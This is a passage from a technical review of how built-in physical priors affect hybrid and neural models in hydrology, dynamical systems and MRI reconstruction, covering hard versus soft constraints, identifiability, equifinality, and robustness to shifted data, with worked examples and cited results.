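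The studies agree that a correct prior helps most when examples are scarce, and that its advantage shrinks as they accumulate. Sometimes the data eventually contain what the prior supplied, and the two models perform equally well, as with the wall materials. If the prior is slightly wrong, the model without it can eventually perform better, as the dense matrix did at 128 × 128 pixels. The evidence therefore supports using some prior with a small dataset, but it doesn't rank the four routes. With a few dozen examples, it is more useful to choose a route based on whether there is an exact operation to build in, an equation to check against, or a large collection of related data.

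## Whether a trained model can ignore its prior

A prior that suits a small dataset is useful only if it still shapes the model's answers after training. Training penalties apply only during training, and the priors from meta-learning and pretraining are stored in weights that later training can overwrite. Hybrids and learned regularisers apply their priors to every new input, which seems to be an advantage, although those priors can still have little influence on the result.

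### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint* holds for every output by construction, while a *soft constraint* only lowers the training loss of outputs that satisfy it. *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019) describes both for networks that act as fast substitutes for a physical model.

The water balance of a catchment, the area that drains into a river, is a simple example. Over a month, the rain P must equal the evaporation E plus the runoff Q plus the change in stored water S. In the soft version, the network outputs E, Q and S, and the loss contains the penalty λ(P − E − Q − S)². In the hard version, the network outputs only E and Q, and a fixed last layer computes S = P − E − Q. The loss still covers all three quantities, so an error in S also trains the network.

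The hard version closes the balance even for weather unlike anything in the training data, but the individual numbers can still be wrong. For example, if E and Q are both 5 mm too high, S is 10 mm too low.

The two versions also differ when the data contradict the law. Suppose a rain gauge misses some rain and records 100 mm, while the measured E, Q and S are 40, 50 and 20 mm, a total of 110 mm. If the loss is the sum of the three squared errors plus the penalty, the outputs that minimise it are each 10λ/(1 + 3λ) mm too low and leave an imbalance of 10/(1 + 3λ) mm. That imbalance is 2.5 mm for λ = 1 and 0.3 mm for λ = 10. The hard version leaves no imbalance, but each output is 3.3 mm too low because the outputs must add up to the gauge's 100 mm.

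*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* tests mass-conserving networks on rainfall and streamflow records and finds that enforcing mass conservation appears to reduce their overall accuracy. The law is correct, but the records contain errors that a less constrained network can learn to offset.

Samadi and Schuppert (2026) argue in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* that exact laws should stay outside the learned part of a model. A law holds regardless of how much data there is, but if the model has to learn it, how well the model satisfies it depends on the size of the training set. For models that output probabilities, they propose measuring the violation rate, the average probability the model gives to solutions that break a known constraint. In their case study, a classification task with noisy labels,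 models with a higher violation rate varied more in accuracy on new data.

Besides simple sums, the technique can handle nonlinear laws and inequalities, such as the rule that an amount of water can't be negative (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019, *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*).

### How a correction can replace the physics

Many hybrids in the natural sciences combine an incomplete law with a network that supplies the missing part:

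dy/dt = F_known(y; k) + F_learned(y).

Here k is an unknown physical parameter. Suppose y is the temperature of an object above its surroundings. An engineer knows that it loses heat at a rate ky but doesn't know k, and is unaware of a small heater inside. The true behaviour is dy/dt = −2y + 1, and the model is dy/dt = −ky + g(y), where g is a network. For every value of k, the correction

g(y) = (k − 2)y + 1

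reproduces the data exactly. With k = 2, the network learns only the heater. With k = 0, it learns everything and the known law contributes nothing, although it is still in the code. The two models make the same predictions until someone changes the physics. If better insulation halves the heat loss, the first model predicts the new temperatures correctly and the second predicts no change at all.

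*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) describes the general case. Data that would determine k in the scientific model alone may no longer determine it once a flexible network is attached, because the network can make the loss equally small for every k. Ordinary penalties on the size of the network's weights do little to recover the right value.

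Yin and colleagues proposed a more specific remedy in 2021 with *APHYNITY*. As Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, describe it, the method looks for the smallest correction that still fits the data:

minimise ‖F_learned‖ over k and F_learned, subject to F_known + F_learned = dy/dt on all the data.

Choosing the smallest correction g rules out k = 0 in the example, but it doesn't always give the true value, k = 2. If the data cover temperatures from 0 to 1, the average of g² is (k − 2)²/3 + (k − 2) + 1, which is smallest at k = 0.5. The correction is then 1 − 1.5y, and the model predicts only a quarter of the true effect of the insulation. If the data cover −1 to 1, so that the object is sometimes colder than its surroundings, the average is (k − 2)²/3 + 1, which is smallest at k = 2. The smallest correction is the right one only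 when the missing physics doesn't resemble the known physics over the observed range.

The APHYNITY formula also assumes that the correction is added to the known law. A *physics-integrated variational autoencoder*, which Takeishi and Kalousis introduced in 2021, can combine the two in other ways. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which infers hidden variables from an observation, and a decoder, which reconstructs the observation from those variables. Here the decoder contains the known equations, so some of the hidden variables are physical parameters, such as a pendulum's frequency, and the rest describe what the equations leave out, such as friction.

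Takeishi and Kalousis found that this structure alone did not tie the model to the equations, so they added three regularisers:

- The first keeps the observations that the whole model generates close to those that the equations generate alone.
- The second concerns the encoder, which begins by removing the effects that the equations can't explain. It penalises the model if the equations, with the inferred parameters, don't reproduce the cleaned observation.
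- The third generates artificial observations from the equations with known parameters, and trains the encoder to recover those parameters.

Each regulariser needs a weight, and the designer has to decide what the equations alone should produce. That becomes difficult when networks and equations are nested inside one another. Takeishi's method from February 2026 needs no such decision. It assumes that the right k leaves the network a simple job, whereas a wrong k works only with finely tuned weights, so that a small change in them ruins the fit. The training therefore minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood of the network's weights φ:

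minimise over k and φ the largest value of L(k, φ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Each update moves φ a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, returns φ to its starting point and applies that gradient. The method does not perturb k, because the problem is that the loss barely changes with k.

Suppose the correction for the heated object is a two-layer network, a·b·y + c. It fits whenever ab = k − 2 and c = 1. The further k is from 2, the larger a or b must be, and the more the output changes if the other shifts slightly. The flattest solution is therefore k = 2, even for data from 0 to 1, where the smallest correction gave k = 0.5. With a one-layer correction, ay + c, the loss is equally flat for every k, so the method makes no difference. Takeishi reports that the method helped to estimate scientific parameters in a range of physical systems, but notes that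 the link between simplicity and correctness can't be guaranteed for every problem. No such rule can separate a missing effect from the known one if both have exactly the same form. For example, if a second process also removed heat in proportion to y, k would absorb it.

### Identifying the missing part from many systems

Data may also fail to determine the network's own hidden variables. Suppose one of them describes friction and the model assumes it follows a bell curve around zero. If we reverse its sign everywhere and let the network reverse it back, the predictions and the bell curve both stay the same. Many other, more complicated transformations also leave both unchanged, so no amount of data of this kind can determine the variable. Researchers call a model *identifiable* if the data allow only one solution or, in some definitions, only solutions that differ by a simple transformation.

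*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning to remove the ambiguity. Its model trains on many systems that obey the same equations with different parameters. For each prediction, the model also receives a few other observations of the same system, which set the assumed distribution of the hidden variables. Hidden variables with their signs reversed, for example, would now have to match a different distribution for every system.

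A theorem shows that this determines the learned part up to a linear transformation if there are at least d·e + 1 sufficiently different systems, where d is the number of hidden variables and e is the number of quantities that describe the distribution of each. For a pendulum with friction and an external force, the missing part has three parameters. Each is described by a mean and a variance, so the theorem requires 3 · 2 + 1 = 7 systems. In the experiment, the correlation between the learned and the true variables passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight.

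The table compares their model with the two earlier methods on this pendulum. The errors are mean squared errors.

| | APHYNITY | Physics-integrated autoencoder | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the physical parameter | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Correlation of the learned variables with the true ones | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Error in reproducing an observed motion | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
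| Error in predicting a new motion of the same pendulum | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

All three models reproduce the observed motion about equally well. Only predicting a new motion from a different starting position shows that the first two have learned the wrong parameters for the pendulum. A good fit to the observed data therefore doesn't show that a hybrid has learned the right parameters, and predicting the same system under new conditions is a much better test.

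The method needs to know which observations come from the same system. For videos of a real double pendulum, Ye and colleagues used the seven preceding snippets, and their method again predicted far better than the earlier ones. In the simulated tests, they also gave the network the correct number of hidden variables, which a user wouldn't know. They didn't compare the hybrid with a purely neural model, so the results don't show how much the physics contributed.

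### Wrong answers about interventions

A study of blood glucose shows what can go wrong when people use such models to make decisions. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, wanted to predict glucose in people with type 1 diabetes in the half hour after exercise. They had data on 143 exercise sessions from 78 people, and they started from an established simulator of insulin and glucose with more than 30 interacting quantities.

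Three hybrids used a reduced version of the simulator. The least flexible let a network vary the simulator's parameters over time, and the second added a learned correction. The most flexible kept only the list of which quantities influence which, and learned the form of every influence. The hybrids generally predicted glucose better than both the full simulator and purely neural models.

Zou and colleagues then simulated three interventions for the same person, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, and checked whether each model picked the one that would raise glucose most. Random guessing would be wrong two times in three. More flexible hybrids made more errors, and most of the hybrid and neural models did no better than guessing.

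People usually take insulin, which lowers glucose, at about the time they eat, so a model can learn that eating lowers glucose. In a simplified example from the paper, an input x₁ raises the outcome and x₂ lowers it, through the term x₁ − x₂, and x₂ is almost exactly 1.5 times x₁ in the data. The term is then approximately −0.5x₁, but so is −2x₁ + x₂, which has both effects the wrong way round. The list of influences fits both expressions because it doesn't give the direction of each effect.

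Their remedy is a second training loss for ranking interventions. During training, the model simulates three interventions whose order is known from medical research, and the loss is high if it gives a low probability to the right one:

loss = (1 − α) · prediction error + α · ranking error.

Increasing α cut the ranking errors sharply, especially in the hybrids, whose prediction error barely changed over a wide range of α. This remedy is a training penalty, so nothing enforces the right order after training. The main tests used the same kinds of intervention as the training, but models trained only on carbohydrates or insulin separately also got better at ranking combinations of the two.

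### Equal fit, different mechanism

Hydrologists call it *equifinality* when different mechanisms explain the same observations equally well. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, measured the extent of equifinality in a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles. The training data include the total water returned to the air, but not how much passes through plants (transpiration) and how much evaporates directly from soil and wet leaves.

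They first trained ten copies from different random seeds, which is the usual check. The share of transpiration ranged by only 0.031 across the copies, so it appeared to be well determined. They then trained ten copies with an extra loss that pushed their transpiration values apart, and altered the optimiser so that this push had almost no effect on the fit to the observations. The range grew to 0.491, and no copy had a higher test loss than the worst ordinary copy.

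So the observations leave the share of transpiration almost open, and the agreement between random seeds came from the training procedure. This also affects the earlier evidence on underspecification from D'Amour and colleagues, who mostly retrained models with new seeds. Differences between seeds prove that the data leave something open, but agreement between them is weak evidence of the opposite. (The test covers one model and one quantity, and the true range could be even wider.)

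More varied experiments can narrow the range of parameter values that fit the data. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) tests a model of a simulated oscillator with two variables, using a known equation for one and a small network for the other. The model fitted the data from a single run accurately, but the widest confidence interval for a parameter was 881%. Using the same amount of data from two runs with different starting positions reduced this to 278%. Removing small and poorly determined weights reduced it to 84% without making the predictions worse.

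### A neural network in charge of a water balance

River models are useful for studying this question on real data, because hydrologists have long records for hundreds of catchments. A classical model represents a catchment as a few connected buckets for snow, soil and groundwater, with fixed parameters that control the flow between them. In a common type of hybrid, an LSTM takes weather data as input and sets new values for these parameters at every time step.

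The buckets conserve water, but they constrain the hybrid only loosely. If a bucket releases a share k of its contents S each day, the flow is kS. If the bucket holds 100 mm and the river should carry 5 mm today and 1 mm tomorrow, the LSTM can set k to 0.05 and then to 1/95. If k can take any value between 0 and 1, a single bucket can reproduce any sequence of flows, as long as it never has to release more water than it holds.

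*To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) compared such a hybrid with a plain LSTM and a classical model in 669 British catchments. Models were scored by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction of streamflow and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average flow. The median was 0.87 for the LSTM, 0.84 for the hybrid and 0.76 for the classical model. The hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments and the LSTM in 3. Most of those 44 were also among the worst for the classical model, so errors in the weather data are a likely cause. The LSTM can learn to correct for missing rain, but the hybrid has to conserve the water it receives.

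Acuña Espinoza and colleagues then replaced the classical model inside the hybrid with worse ones, including a single bucket and a deliberately nonsensical one in which rain goes straight into groundwater, rises through the soil and only then reaches the river. The LSTM compensated effectively for these defects, so they advise against choosing the structure of such a hybrid by its streamflow score. They are more positive about hybrids with a well-tested structure, because these also gave realistic values for quantities absent from the training data, such as soil moisture.

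Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, cast doubt on that last argument. They point out that hybrids with a wrong structure also matched independent soil data well in the earlier study. To find out which part of a hybrid accounts for its performance, they measured the entropy of the LSTM's output and memory, a measure of how much they vary. They reason that the LSTM can leave the parameters almost constant if the buckets describe the catchment well, but has to keep adjusting them if the buckets are wrong.

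They found that the performance came mostly from the LSTM. The buckets often added very little, and sometimes they made the task harder. The LSTM also learned to bypass the buckets by setting some parameters to constant values at which they had no effect, and varying others so that the effect of a store cancelled out. For instance, if k is always 1, the bucket empties every day and has no effect. This is direct evidence that a hybrid can bypass its physics even when the physics is part of the computation. The bypassing can also be informative, since a store that the LSTM consistently switches off is probably one that the catchment doesn't need.

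The data may determine some features of a model better than others. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) builds both classical structures and more flexible networks from the same mass-conserving units, and selects the best version of each for 513 catchments. The two selections had the same number of stores (one or two) in 386 catchments but exactly the same structure in only 173, although overall accuracy hardly changed. So a good fit can indicate roughly how much memory a catchment has, but is poor evidence of how its stores are connected.

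### Testing the laws directly

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model obeys a physical law, but this can be tested directly. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) provides 37 such tests for river models, of which 24 concern mass, 7 energy and 6 momentum. Each test generates artificial weather, runs the model and applies fixed pass criteria. About half run the model twice with one change, such as warmer air or a larger storm, and check whether the response is physically possible.

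An experiment with two simple models shows why this is necessary. One conserved water, and the other lost 15% of it to a hidden leak. After calibration on the same streamflow record, the first had an efficiency of 0.97 and the second 0.93. Both are very good by a common guideline, which sets the threshold at 0.75.

Li and colleagues ran the probes on 32 models. Three were reference models with exact physics, which passed everything. The 22 process-based models, which hydrologists built from physical equations, passed 76% of the probes that applied to them, and the seven AI-based models passed 74%. Five of these seven are training stages of a single mass-conserving network, and one of the others has a classical bucket model at its core, so the similar pass rates are weak evidence about ordinary neural networks. Of all model-probe combinations, 49% have no result, mostly because the model doesn't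 output the quantities the probe needs.

The mass-conserving network satisfied its hard constraint, with a water balance accurate to within 0.001% of the rain. But all five versions failed other probes, from two for a version from early in training to six for a late one. In the late version, doubling the largest storm increased the runoff by 1.17 times the extra rain. The network can do this without breaking the balance by releasing stored water, but a real catchment wouldn't behave this way.

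One of the deliberately broken test models sets its storage to whatever closes the water balance, much like the fixed last layer in the earlier example. The balance is always perfect, but the amount of stored water drifts outside its physical range.

The only ordinary LSTM in the comparison is a flood-forecasting model that outputs only streamflow, so only 11 of the probes applied to it, and it failed six. When Li and colleagues enlarged the biggest storm up to tenfold, only 35 of the 526 mm of extra rain (7%) reached the river in the LSTM's predictions, compared with at least 56% in the simplest exact model. After two years without rain, the LSTM still predicted that the river would flow at a constant rate.

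These failures may occur because the LSTM learned the wrong physics or because the artificial catchment is too different from its training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the probes can't always distinguish between these explanations. The software that connects each model to the test also affects the results.

Hand-written physics does not guarantee that a model uses its inputs either. When Li and colleagues withdrew 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, 20 of the 27 models tested this way showed no change in any quantity. A model can ignore an input because nobody wrote the equation that uses it. All of them easily closed the overall balance, and most failures involved responses to changes or stores that exceeded their limits.

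When tuning, a developer can choose between stages of the same network by their probe results as well as their streamflow accuracy, because stages with equally good water balances differ in how many probes they fail.

### Unrolled networks beyond their trained depth

An unrolled network can depart from its prior in another way. Extra steps bring the original solver closer to the solution, but extra layers may not do the same for the network, because training only rewards the answer after the last layer.

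In the sparse recovery example, the solver ISTA minimises ½(1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂)² + 0.1(|x₁| + |x₂|), whose solution is (0.9, 0). A single layer with a step size of 1.8 and a threshold of 0.9 reaches this solution from zero. Applying the same layer again gives (0.18, 0), then (0.756, 0), and the result eventually settles at (0.5, 0). The objective is 0.095 at (0.9, 0) and 0.175 at (0.5, 0), so repeating the layer makes the answer worse. The layer still contains H and has the form of a solver step, but it solves a different problem.

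The damage depends on how far training has moved the layers from the original solver. The five-layer network with a step size of 0.8 and falling thresholds also reaches (0.9, 0). Repeating its last layer moves the answer only to (0.907, 0), because that layer is still close to a genuine ISTA step.

If an unrolled network's layers no longer act like a solver, this may not matter to a user who always runs it at its trained depth. It does matter to a user who adds layers for more accuracy or interprets the output as the minimum of a known objective. Deep equilibrium models and learned regularisers don't have this weakness, because their output is defined as the point where the iteration settles. Running a few extra layers is a quick test of an unrolled network. If the output hardly changes, its layers still act like a solver.

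### Meta-learners that ignore their examples

A meta-learner can fail in the opposite way, by relying on its prior so much that it ignores the new data. If one set of starting weights already solves every training task, the gradients in MAML's inner update are zero and the weights don't change. Meta-training then ends with a perfect score, although the model has never needed to adapt to a task's examples.

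A network can easily learn by accident to ignore the labelled examples that come with each task. Suppose every task is to tell two kinds of animal apart, and the designer always labels cats 0 and dogs 1, horses 0 and cows 1, and so on. The network can then memorise each animal's label without using the examples. On a new pair, such as foxes and wolves, only the examples show which animal is 0 and which is 1, but the network has learned to ignore them. If the designer instead assigns the labels at random for every task, memorising no longer works and the network has to use the examples.

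Sometimes an input identifies the task. For example, a model might learn to predict a day's temperatures from a few early readings, with the weather station's location as an extra input. If each station has its own typical curve, the model can memorise these curves and ignore the readings. Removing the location would force the model to use the readings, but it would also discard some useful information.

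How much harm this does depends on the method. MAML still runs gradient descent on the new examples, so it can learn something from them, although meta-training hasn't prepared its starting weights for that. A prior-data fitted network doesn't update its weights on a new task, so if it has learned to ignore the examples, it can't recover. TabPFN's training avoids the problem because the same row of numbers can have different labels in different synthetic tables, so no single rule fits every table.

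### Good predictions without the law behind them

A large pretrained model raises a related question, since nobody chose its prior explicitly. If it predicts a physical system accurately, it may or may not have learned the law that governs the system. Planets on circular orbits show how the two can come apart. If a planet moves through an angle δ in each time step and p_t is its position relative to the sun, then

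p_{t+1} = 2cos(δ) · p_t − p_{t−1}.

A model can work out cos(δ) from three earlier positions and then predict the planet's path indefinitely. This rule doesn't include force or mass, and it would work equally well if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Perfect predictions are therefore no evidence that the model has learned Newton's law.

An *inductive-bias probe* tests for the law more directly. The tester fine-tunes the model on a few examples of a new quantity that follows from the law, then checks how it generalises. Suppose the quantity is the force on planets of equal mass, and the examples are a force of 1 at distance 1 and a force of 0.25 at distance 2. Newton's law gives 0.11 at distance 3, while a straight line through the two examples gives −0.5, which would push the planet away from the sun. Both rules fit the examples, so the model's answer at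 distance 3 shows which rule its pretraining favours.

Fine-tuning can reveal the tendencies a model acquired in pretraining, because they will shape what it learns next. If pretraining on orbits has taught a model rules that apply only to paths, it will need many more examples to learn forces than a model with Newton's law built in, which needs only one to fix the strength of the sun's pull. This test covers only the law the tester has in mind, so a model that fails it might still have learned another useful description of the same system.

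## Which route copes better with shifted data

A hybrid model that contains Newton's law ought to keep working on orbits unlike those in its training data, because the law applies to planets at any distance from the sun. Advocates of hybrids often give this as a reason for building laws in. But a hybrid also has learned parts, and a change in the data may affect those parts most.

Distribution shift covers several kinds of change. The inputs can change, as when a network trained on knee scans has to reconstruct brain scans. The measurement process can change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or takes fewer readings to save time. A physical parameter can leave its training range, as when a model trained on short pendulums is applied to a long one. An event such as a flood can be more extreme than any on record.

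The single noisy pixel from the discussion of regularisers shows why these changes need different remedies. Its true value had variance 0.04 and the noise had variance 0.01, so the best estimate from a reading y was 0.8y. If a new scanner raises the noise variance to 0.04, the best factor falls to 0.5. A network that has learned the old factor still multiplies by 0.8, which makes its average squared error 36% larger than necessary. With a learned regulariser, the user only has to raise the weight α from 0.01 to 0.04. The solver then minimises ½(x − y)² + 0.5x², which gives 0.5y.

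If the scanner stays the same but the images change, so that the variance of the true value rises to 0.16, the best factor is 0.94. The network and the regulariser both still use 0.8, so both again have 36% more squared error than necessary. The regulariser's description of the device is separate from its description of the images, which helps only when the device changes.

### Physical parameters outside the training range

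Wehenkel and colleagues studied hybrids that must work for a whole family of systems, such as pendulums with different natural frequencies. These hybrids learn a correction for physics that the equations leave out, such as friction. They also learn an encoder, a network that estimates the equations' physical parameters from a short recording of a system.

The equations in a hybrid model hold for any parameter value, but the encoder that estimates the parameter is purely data-driven. Suppose an object starts 1 degree warmer than its surroundings and cools at rate k per hour, so that after one hour it is e^(−k) degrees warmer. The training objects have k between 1 and 2, which gives readings between 0.37 and 0.14. If the encoder has learned a straight line through these two endpoints, its estimates are tolerable within that range, such as 1.62 for an object with k = 1.5. For a well-insulated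 object with k = 0.2, the reading is 0.82 and the encoder estimates k = −0.94. The hybrid then predicts that the object will heat up, even though its cooling equation is correct.

Wehenkel and colleagues use the equations to repair the encoder, which they call *expert augmentation*. It has four steps:

1. Train the hybrid in the usual way.
2. With the help of an expert, choose a range of physical parameters wide enough to include the conditions that the model may meet later.
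3. For each training system, infer the part that the equations don't cover, such as the amount of friction. Draw new physical parameters from the wide range, and run the equations and the learned correction to produce an artificial recording.
4. Freeze the correction, and retrain the encoder on the real and artificial recordings together. The true parameters of the artificial recordings are known, so the loss can also penalise errors in estimating them.

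In the cooling example, the engineer would draw k between 0.1 and 3, compute the readings, and train the encoder on those as well.

They tested this on three simulated systems. The first was a pendulum whose equations left out friction, with training frequencies between 1.5 and 3.1 and test frequencies between 0.5 and 1.5. The others were an electrical circuit with an unmodelled resistance and a chemical system whose equations described how substances spread but not how they reacted. The table shows APHYNITY's mean squared errors, converted from the average log error over ten runs.

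| System | Inside the training range | Outside it | Outside it, after expert augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.067 | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.0018 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Chemical reaction and diffusion | 0.055 | 2.7 | 0.055 |

The shift multiplied the error by 6 for the pendulum and by about 50 for the other two systems. Augmentation removed the whole increase for two systems but helped little with the circuit, whose parameters are hard to infer from a recording. Similarly, the physics-integrated autoencoder's error outside the range fell from 0.30 to 0.045 for the pendulum and from 2.5 to 0.03 for the chemical system, but did not fall for the circuit.

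The test on real data used 21 videos of a double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. Each video lasts about 40 seconds, and friction slows the arms throughout. Wehenkel and colleagues trained on the last 16 seconds of each video and tested on the first 12, when the arms move faster. The encoder had to estimate the starting speeds of both arms. APHYNITY predicted the motion better with augmentation than without it, and better than the frictionless equations alone or a purely learned model. Augmentation also cut its error in the estimated speeds by up to half.

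However, the range of artificial speeds was chosen from the distribution of speeds in all the data, including the test portion. A user who doesn't know which speeds to expect would have to guess the range. A range that is too narrow gives no protection outside it, and one that is too wide uses up the encoder's capacity on cases that never occur. The method also assumes that the learned correction remains accurate for the new parameters. When the friction shifted moderately, the augmented models still did better than the originals, but the benefit shrank as the shift grew.

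The encoder causes the failure, so another remedy is to remove it and fit k to each new recording with an optimiser. This takes longer for each system, but the estimate of k is not limited to a training range.

### Measurement physics in MRI

MRI researchers have studied shifted data more than most, and their best networks include the physics of the scanner. The two-pixel image from the discussion of data-consistency layers shows how much protection this physics gives. The scanner measures only the sum of the pixels. Suppose the left pixel is brighter by 2 in every training image, so the network always proposes that difference. If the true image is (3, 1), the measured sum is 4 and the network's result is correct. If a new anatomy gives (1, 3), the sum is still 4, so the network again returns (3, 1), which matches the measurement but has the bright spot on the wrong side. The physics protects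 only the measured part of the image, so a change in anatomy causes errors in the unmeasured part.

Early warnings came from deliberate attacks. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and CT. For each network f, they searched for a small change r to the image that made

‖f(y + Hr) − f(y)‖

as large as possible. One of the six was a variational network trained on knees, with the scanner's physics in every layer. A barely visible change was enough to produce substantial false structures in its output, though it had no effect on a classical method based on sparsity.

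In one test, letters and card symbols were added to the images as stand-ins for small tumours, and a CT network trained only on ellipses lost all of them. In another, the networks received more readings than they had trained with, which ought to improve any reconstruction. Of the five networks that could accept extra readings, three got worse, the variational network stopped improving, and only one got better. This is a realistic shift because a technician can change the number of readings from scan to scan.

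The comparison with the classical method was one-sided, because Antun and colleagues had tailored each disturbance to a network. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, also searched for disturbances that would harm the classical method, and found them. Each method was vulnerable to its own worst case and only mildly affected by the worst case of others. (The search can miss the true worst case, so it can't rank the methods.)

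The same paper has a more practical test. It compares four ways of reconstructing an MRI image from a quarter of the readings:

- a U-Net, which has no physics in its layers;
- the end-to-end variational network, an unrolled network that includes data consistency;
- an untrained network, which starts from random weights for every scan and adjusts them until its output matches the readings;
- the classical sparsity method.

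Darestani and colleagues trained or tuned all four methods on one dataset and tested them on knee images from another dataset, on a different part of the body, and on the 100 hardest images out of 995. In each test, all four lost a similar amount of accuracy, and their ranking usually stayed the same. The variational network remained the best, but building in the measurement physics did not reduce the accuracy it lost.

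The variational network had an additional problem because it works directly on the scanner's frequency readings. The knee scans from the other collection had a different frequency resolution, and the network was particularly sensitive to this change unless the data were adjusted manually.

The classical method lost as much accuracy as the trained ones, which is surprising because its only link to the training data is a setting such as λ. Part of the loss must come from the images themselves, because some are harder for any method to reconstruct. The knee images from the other collection, for instance, had thinner slices and more noise. A fall in accuracy on new data therefore doesn't prove that a network's prior is too narrow. A better measure is the gap in accuracy on the new data between a network trained elsewhere and the same network trained on that kind of data.

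### Where the unrolled networks fail

*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that physics-guided networks may still generalise poorly outside their training domain. In *UEPS*, Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced much of this problem to the sensitivity maps in the matrix H, one for each of the scanner's receiving coils. Older unrolled networks took these maps from separate calibration software, but the leading ones estimate them with a network of their own, so part of the "known" physics in these hybrids is learned.

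Zhou and colleagues trained on brain scans from one large dataset and tested on ten others, which differed in anatomy, manufacturer, field strength and coils. They first checked the coil sensitivity maps alone, by using them to combine complete images from all the coils. The maps learned by the end-to-end variational network were 0.67 dB worse than those from classical software on brain scans like the training data, and 3.55 dB worse on average on the ten shifted datasets. On the shifted datasets, errors in the final images appeared in the same places as errors in the maps.

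They then built an unrolled network without maps. It processes each coil's image separately, keeps the data-consistency step, and combines the coil images at the end by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The two designs performed almost equally well on familiar scans, at 41.93 dB with maps and 41.90 dB without. On the shifted datasets, the average was 35.33 dB with maps and 37.54 dB without. The new design does not use the information in the relations between coils, but it did better on the shifted data because it no longer depends on a fragile estimate of the maps.

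Zhou and colleagues also used the fact that scanners usually skip readings along one axis only, which produces ghost copies of the anatomy along that axis. They let each part of the image draw mostly on parts in the same row and the rows next to it. This design reached 38.13 dB on their test sets, while four general-purpose alternatives reached between 37.36 and 38.01. So exact knowledge of the physics helped a little on shifted data, and the estimated knowledge did harm. All of these tests used the same sampling pattern as the training, so they don't cover the change in the number of readings that caused problems for Antun and colleagues' networks.

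### Broader training data

Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, found that the training data mattered more than the architecture. They trained U-Nets, transformers and end-to-end variational networks on 13 datasets with a total of 413,000 image slices, and tested them on four others. All three types did much better on the new datasets than the same networks trained on one large collection, and did no worse on that collection. On one set of brain scans, the variational network almost matched a version trained on the same kind of scan, but a gap usually remained on the other sets.

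Diverse training data may help because it is more likely to contain something close to the new images. Lin and Heckel measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and the average similarity rose and fell with accuracy. Diverse data can also make up for missing cases. Networks trained on 4,500 brain images without visible disease reconstructed diseased regions about as accurately as networks also trained on 2,500 diseased images, possibly because the healthy images came from many scanners and settings.

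Collecting such data is difficult because hospitals seldom keep the raw readings. Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, generate them instead. They start with ordinary photographs and use two colour channels as the two components of an MRI signal. For each example, they simulate a new set of coils with random sensitivity maps, apply the Fourier transform, add noise at a level that varies widely between examples, and remove some of the readings. This produces a set of incomplete readings paired with the true image, which together follow the physics of MRI but contain no anatomy.

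A transformer with very little MRI-specific structure, trained on 1.1 million simulated examples and a set of real brain scans, beat the best competing method by 1.06 to 3.95 dB on eight shifted benchmarks. Its accuracy fell by at most 5.64 dB from familiar to unfamiliar scans, compared with up to 10.01 dB for the end-to-end variational network trained on the real scans alone. A version trained without real scans was only slightly worse on the shifted benchmarks.

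The difference was larger in radiologists' ratings than in these figures. Two radiologists rated reconstructions of 150 brain scans from 50 people without knowing which method had produced them. When the methods used about a third of the scanner measurements, the radiologists judged every image from the transformer fit for diagnosis and none from the variational network. With about a fifth, they rejected at most 4% of the transformer's images but between 66% and 100% of the variational network's, depending on the type of scan.

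The two models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of built-in physics. Shang and colleagues also trained the end-to-end variational network on the simulated examples. It then did well on familiar scans, but the transformer was still better on shifted ones. However, the variational network uses learned sensitivity maps, which Zhou and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, had already identified as its weak point. The experiment did not include an unrolled network without maps, so the result is better evidence against the learned maps than against the data consistency built into hybrids.

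The transformer also used prior knowledge, because its training data were simulated with the scanner's equations. Training data is the first entry point for prior knowledge in the taxonomy by von Rueden and colleagues. Expert augmentation takes the same approach for a pendulum. In both cases the researchers trust an equation beyond the range of their real data and use it to produce examples there. This protects the model only against shifts that the simulation covers. When Shang and colleagues left a sampling pattern out of the training, accuracy on that pattern dropped markedly. A data-consistency layer receives the pattern as an input, so its own calculation is right for any pattern, even if the learned layers around it have to adjust.

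All the MRI results in this section come from complete scans from which the researchers later removed readings. Patient movement during a scan that is actually shortened causes other problems.

### Adapting to each new scan

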